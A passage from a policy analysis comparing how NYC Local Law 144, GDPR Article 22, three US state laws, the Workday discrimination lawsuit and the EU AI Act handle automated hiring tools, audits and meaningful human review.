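The median is a poor cut-off for auditing a tool that picks a shortlist. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 260 of the men and 240 of the women score above the median. The published audit would show an impact ratio of 0.92, which is close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 100, made up of 65 men and 35 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.54.

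The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The notice must tell candidates that they can ask for an alternative selection process. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, points out that the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for instance for a disabled applicant. Lawyers sometimes call this provision a right to opt out despite that limit.

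For that study, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time. Only 11 employers had published both documents. The researchers drew their sample mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so retail chains and warehouses may behave differently, and the students could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Other counts were also low. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, had found five companies' results by mid-September, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports nineteen audits in the first six months.

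### Who decides whether the law applies

These numbers do not measure the rate of non-compliance, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under DCWP's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

Suppose the supermarket chain opens a store in New York and combines its CV score with a recruiter's rating and a skills test. If the score counts for 40% and the other two for 30% each, the law covers the scorer. If the chain cuts the score to 30% and raises the recruiter's rating to 40%, the law no longer covers it, although the program and its faults are the same. Few employers assign explicit weights, so coverage usually depends on how the employer describes its recruiters' work. As a result, two companies can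 use an identical model and both obey the law, even if only one has it audited.

The researchers call the result *null compliance*. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no audit on its website does not use such a tool, uses one that it regards as outside the law, is still looking for an auditor, or has an audit that it prefers not to post. When the team wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said that the law did not apply to them. One of the others used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. This is a form of compliance, but it does not show whether applicants in New York were better off as a result.

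Employers also have a financial reason to stay outside the law's scope. Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. An employer that publishes a low impact ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim that could cost far more.

This probably distorts what the public sees. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half of the audits find a low ratio. If employers publish 20 of the 50 good reports and one of the 50 bad ones, 95% of the published reports will look good. Counting ratios also makes the tools look better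 than they are, because a tool that disadvantages one group may produce a single low ratio among thirty normal ones. The reports also left out a fifth of the ratios, because DCWP lets auditors omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Most of the omitted ratios concerned indigenous groups.

### A regulator that waited for complaints

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. The agency relied mainly on complaints and received very few. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) attributes this partly to the city's helpline, where 75% of the calls the Comptroller's staff made to report a problem with a hiring tool never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,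 NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way employers had posted the results. The way DCWP chose the companies also limited its review. It took them from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits, so it checked only employers that had made some effort and missed any that had published nothing.

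Sources disagree on whether the agency could have done more. *Null Compliance* interprets the law as giving DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the agency rarely attempted it. DCWP blamed a lack of resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would have been unlikely to see such evidence if most complaints never reached it. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

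The agency has since become more combative. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission, a larger budget and a new research and analytics division. The commissioner's priorities include algorithmic decision-making, pricing and subscriptions, so the new staff will have to divide their attention between hiring tools and other issues.

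Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. *Null Compliance* says the law could have reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to observe, and that the published audits cannot show which. The pymetrics records that Bommasani and colleagues analysed stop in December 2022, half a year before enforcement began. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), which came more than four years after the city passed the audit law, orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

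### Europe's rule on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR is older and, on paper, much stronger. Since May 2018 it has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

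The word "solely" in Article 22 creates the same difficulty as the weighting test in New York, because an organisation that puts a person at the end of the process can argue that the article no longer applies. Baum and Laux treat a compulsory sign-off as a necessary part of the decision process "however routine" it is. But European courts have not accepted that human presence alone is enough under Article 22. If it were, a recruiter could meet the requirement by approving every score unread.

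The leading case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which would not explain in detail how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that only the bank had made a decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the score was calculated.

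The reasoning fits hiring well. If the supermarket chain almost always rejects applicants with low scores, it cannot safely argue that a recruiter's final confirmation makes the decision human. The vendor's position is less clear. SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business, but a vendor often processes applicants' data only on the employer's behalf. In that case, the employer would probably be responsible for both the score and the rejection.

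Whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score still depends on how much weight the score is given, and the people who use the score are the ones who know that. After the ruling, SCHUFA said that most of its customers had told it the score was important to them but not usually decisive on its own. Some of them may be right. Unlike in New York, a data protection authority can investigate such an answer, and a court can reject it.

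### Symbolic review at Uber and Ola

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's argument that human review took its decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. It said that its risk team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. But Uber did not show the appeal court what qualifications the staff had or how much they could influence the result, and the staff had not spoken to the drivers. The court concluded that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act, so Article 22 applied.

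In a parallel case against the ride-hailing company Ola, the court found that several of Ola's processes counted as automated decisions, including the "fraud probability scores" it gave its drivers. In both cases the drivers wanted to know how the software had assessed them, and the court ordered the companies to tell them more.

These rulings come closest to a judicial test of whether human review is real. The courts considered the reviewer's competence, her influence on the result, and whether she heard from the person concerned. An authority could use the first two factors to interpret Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires oversight to be effective. The article does not require anyone to hear from the person concerned.

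But enforcement was slow. The drivers sued over the deactivations in 2020 and won two and a half years later. Uber then failed to comply fully, and in October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered it to pay €584,000 in accumulated penalties. The drivers also had help from a drivers' union and a campaign group, which rejected job applicants seldom have. Regulators have acted in some cases. Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly over automated decisions about its riders, and fined it another €5 million in 2024. The second fine is good evidence that the authority checked on the company, but it gives little reason to think the first fine changed the company's behaviour. No study seems to have measured whether Article 22 has made wrong decisions less common.

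Legislators have been loosening the rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the new wording, such a decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The proposal was in a separate bill from the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the law of July 2026 left Article 22 unchanged. The United Kingdom has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the general restriction with a permission subject to safeguards and kept the stricter rule only for decisions that use special category data. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which makes this point clearer than it is in the GDPR.

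### Three American states

Several US states have since written their own rules. California's and Colorado's take effect in January 2027, so only the Illinois law has a track record, and it is less than a year old. For now, the state rules are more useful for comparing how legislators deal with human review than for judging whether they work.

| | California | Colorado | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
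| Applies from | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
| Can human review take a hiring tool out of scope? | Yes, if it passes a three-part test | Only if the tool's output is a trivial factor or does not affect the outcome | The law has no such exception |
| What the applicant gets | Notice, information about the decision and, with exceptions, an opt-out or a human appeal | Notice and, after a rejection, an explanation and human review on request | Notice and protection from discriminatory use |
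| Who enforces it | Privacy agency and attorney general | Attorney general | State human rights agency, and applicants through the courts |

California's rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), an employer that wants to stay outside them must show that a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is much more demanding than New York's, which depends only on how much weight the output carries, and Uber's risk team would probably have failed it. But the employer is the first to judge whether it has passed, and experiments have found that competent people with full authority still follow biased recommendations, so an employer could meet all three requirements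 with a reviewer who corrects nothing.

California exempts many of the hiring tools its rules cover from the opt-out and the appeal. To qualify, the employer must use the tool solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, and the tool must work for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The supermarket chain would certainly claim this exemption for its CV scorer. Separate state employment regulations, in force since October 2025, give it some reason to test that claim, because they treat an employer's testing for bias, or the lack of it, as relevant evidence in a discrimination case. New York's law comes close to discouraging testing, because an employer that tests and publishes the results takes on more risk than one that doesn't.

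Colorado's test is the broadest of the three. It covers a tool that guides or assists a decision and "materially influences" it, meaning the tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. An employer could not avoid the law by lowering the weight of a tool's score from 40% to 30%. After rejecting an applicant, the employer has to describe the tool's role in plain language. The applicant can have incorrect personal facts corrected, but not scores or predictions.

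Colorado's legislature passed a broad AI act in 2024, to start in February 2026, and then postponed it to June. According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), the state repealed and replaced the act on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, reports that individuals cannot sue under the new law and that, until 2030, companies have 60 days to correct a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated.

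The detailed rules were still in draft in October. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that final rules will arrive only shortly before the starting date. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but the Chamber wants at least twelve months' grace instead. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended because of a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the earlier act. Crenshaw's comments, written later, discuss only the promised leniency, so it is unclear how far any suspension extends to the new law. Either way, applicants in Colorado have so far gained nothing from more than two years of legislation.

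Illinois took a simpler approach by amending its Human Rights Act. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), employers must give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and may not use it in a way that discriminates. The law does not require an audit, and it leaves employers to work out how to avoid discriminating.

### A discrimination case against a vendor

The most consequential American case so far rests on laws that do not mention AI. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at employers that use Workday's recruitment software and got none. In 2023 he sued Workday itself, alleging that its algorithms had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026).

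US employment law mainly covers employers, so the first dispute was over whether a software vendor could be liable. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed the job of rejecting candidates to its software. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so.

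In the latest substantive ruling, in June 2026, Judge Lin refused to dismiss the claims against Workday under California's civil rights laws (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). Workday had argued that those laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that Lin called this argument "odd" at the hearing because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every other state and country instead. *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit* (Morgan, 2026) connects the decision to the company's California headquarters.

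On 10 November Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" at issue, the same argument SCHUFA made. It adds that the plaintiffs challenge three different features, which two companies built from different data, and that each customer chooses whether to use them and how to configure them. This second argument is stronger, because if the software behaves differently at each of several hundred employers, one trial may not be able to establish how it affected all of the applicants.

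No court has found that Workday's software discriminates, but the case has shown that general discrimination law can apply to a vendor without any duty specific to AI. Plaintiffs can demand internal documents and data, which Local Law 144 does not provide for, so Workday cannot end the inquiry by declaring its product out of scope. However, more than three years after Mobley sued, the parties are still arguing about who may be part of the case.

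### What carries over to the AI Act

The AI Act has largely avoided New York's mistake on scope, at least for hiring. An employer cannot take a CV scorer out of the high-risk class by giving a recruiter more say in the decision, because classification depends on the tool's purpose. The risk of null compliance is greater in infrastructure. A provider that decides its grid monitor is not a safety component need not register it or record its reasons. An authority that finds no entry in the register will therefore be unable to tell whether the system is exempt or the provider has failed to comply, as the Cornell students were with New York employers.

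For hiring tools, the public EU database should supply the list New York never had. A researcher will be able to count the registered products and ask their vendors for evidence. The list will be incomplete, because it need not include the exempt tools from before December 2027, and private employers do not have to register which tools they use. An applicant could learn from the database that a scorer exists, but not whether the supermarket chain uses it.

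The sanctions are also much heavier than New York's. A provider or deployer that breaches its main high-risk duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). For a vendor with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million, more than fifty times the maximum fine for a year-long violation in New York. National market surveillance authorities can demand documentation and datasets, and sometimes source code, without waiting for a complaint. Still, the GDPR has allowed larger fines than these since 2018, and DCWP made little use of its powers. The size of the maximum fine probably matters less than whether the authority has staff who can read a bias audit and spot its problems.

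In one respect the AI Act is weaker than Local Law 144. New York requires an independent auditor and a published result, whereas the provider of a European hiring tool certifies its own compliance. The provider must put the tool's instructions for use in the public database, but these need to give its performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". New York's requirement doesn't guarantee independence, since the Comptroller questioned whether some auditors were independent. A European vendor can also keep an unflattering test result in its technical file, so it has less to fear from testing than a New York employer, but outsiders depend even more on the authority to inspect that file.

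None of these laws has produced a comparison of who passed screening before and after it applied, which is the evidence that would matter most. Collecting it would take planning. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, and a new rule raises the women's rate to 42.5%, moving the impact ratio from 0.80 to 0.85. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual level of confidence, a researcher would need records on about 6,000 women from before the rule and 6,000 from after. A large vendor has that many records, but most single employers don't, and New York's annual summaries don't cover the period before the law.

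European authorities still have a year to collect baseline figures for hiring tools. After December 2027, the exemption for older tools will also create a comparison group, because products that don't meet the new requirements will be sold alongside products that do. The comparison would need care, since a vendor that leaves its old model alone to keep the exemption may differ in other ways from one that redesigns it. It would also need selection rates by group for both kinds of product, which the Act does not require vendors or employers to report.
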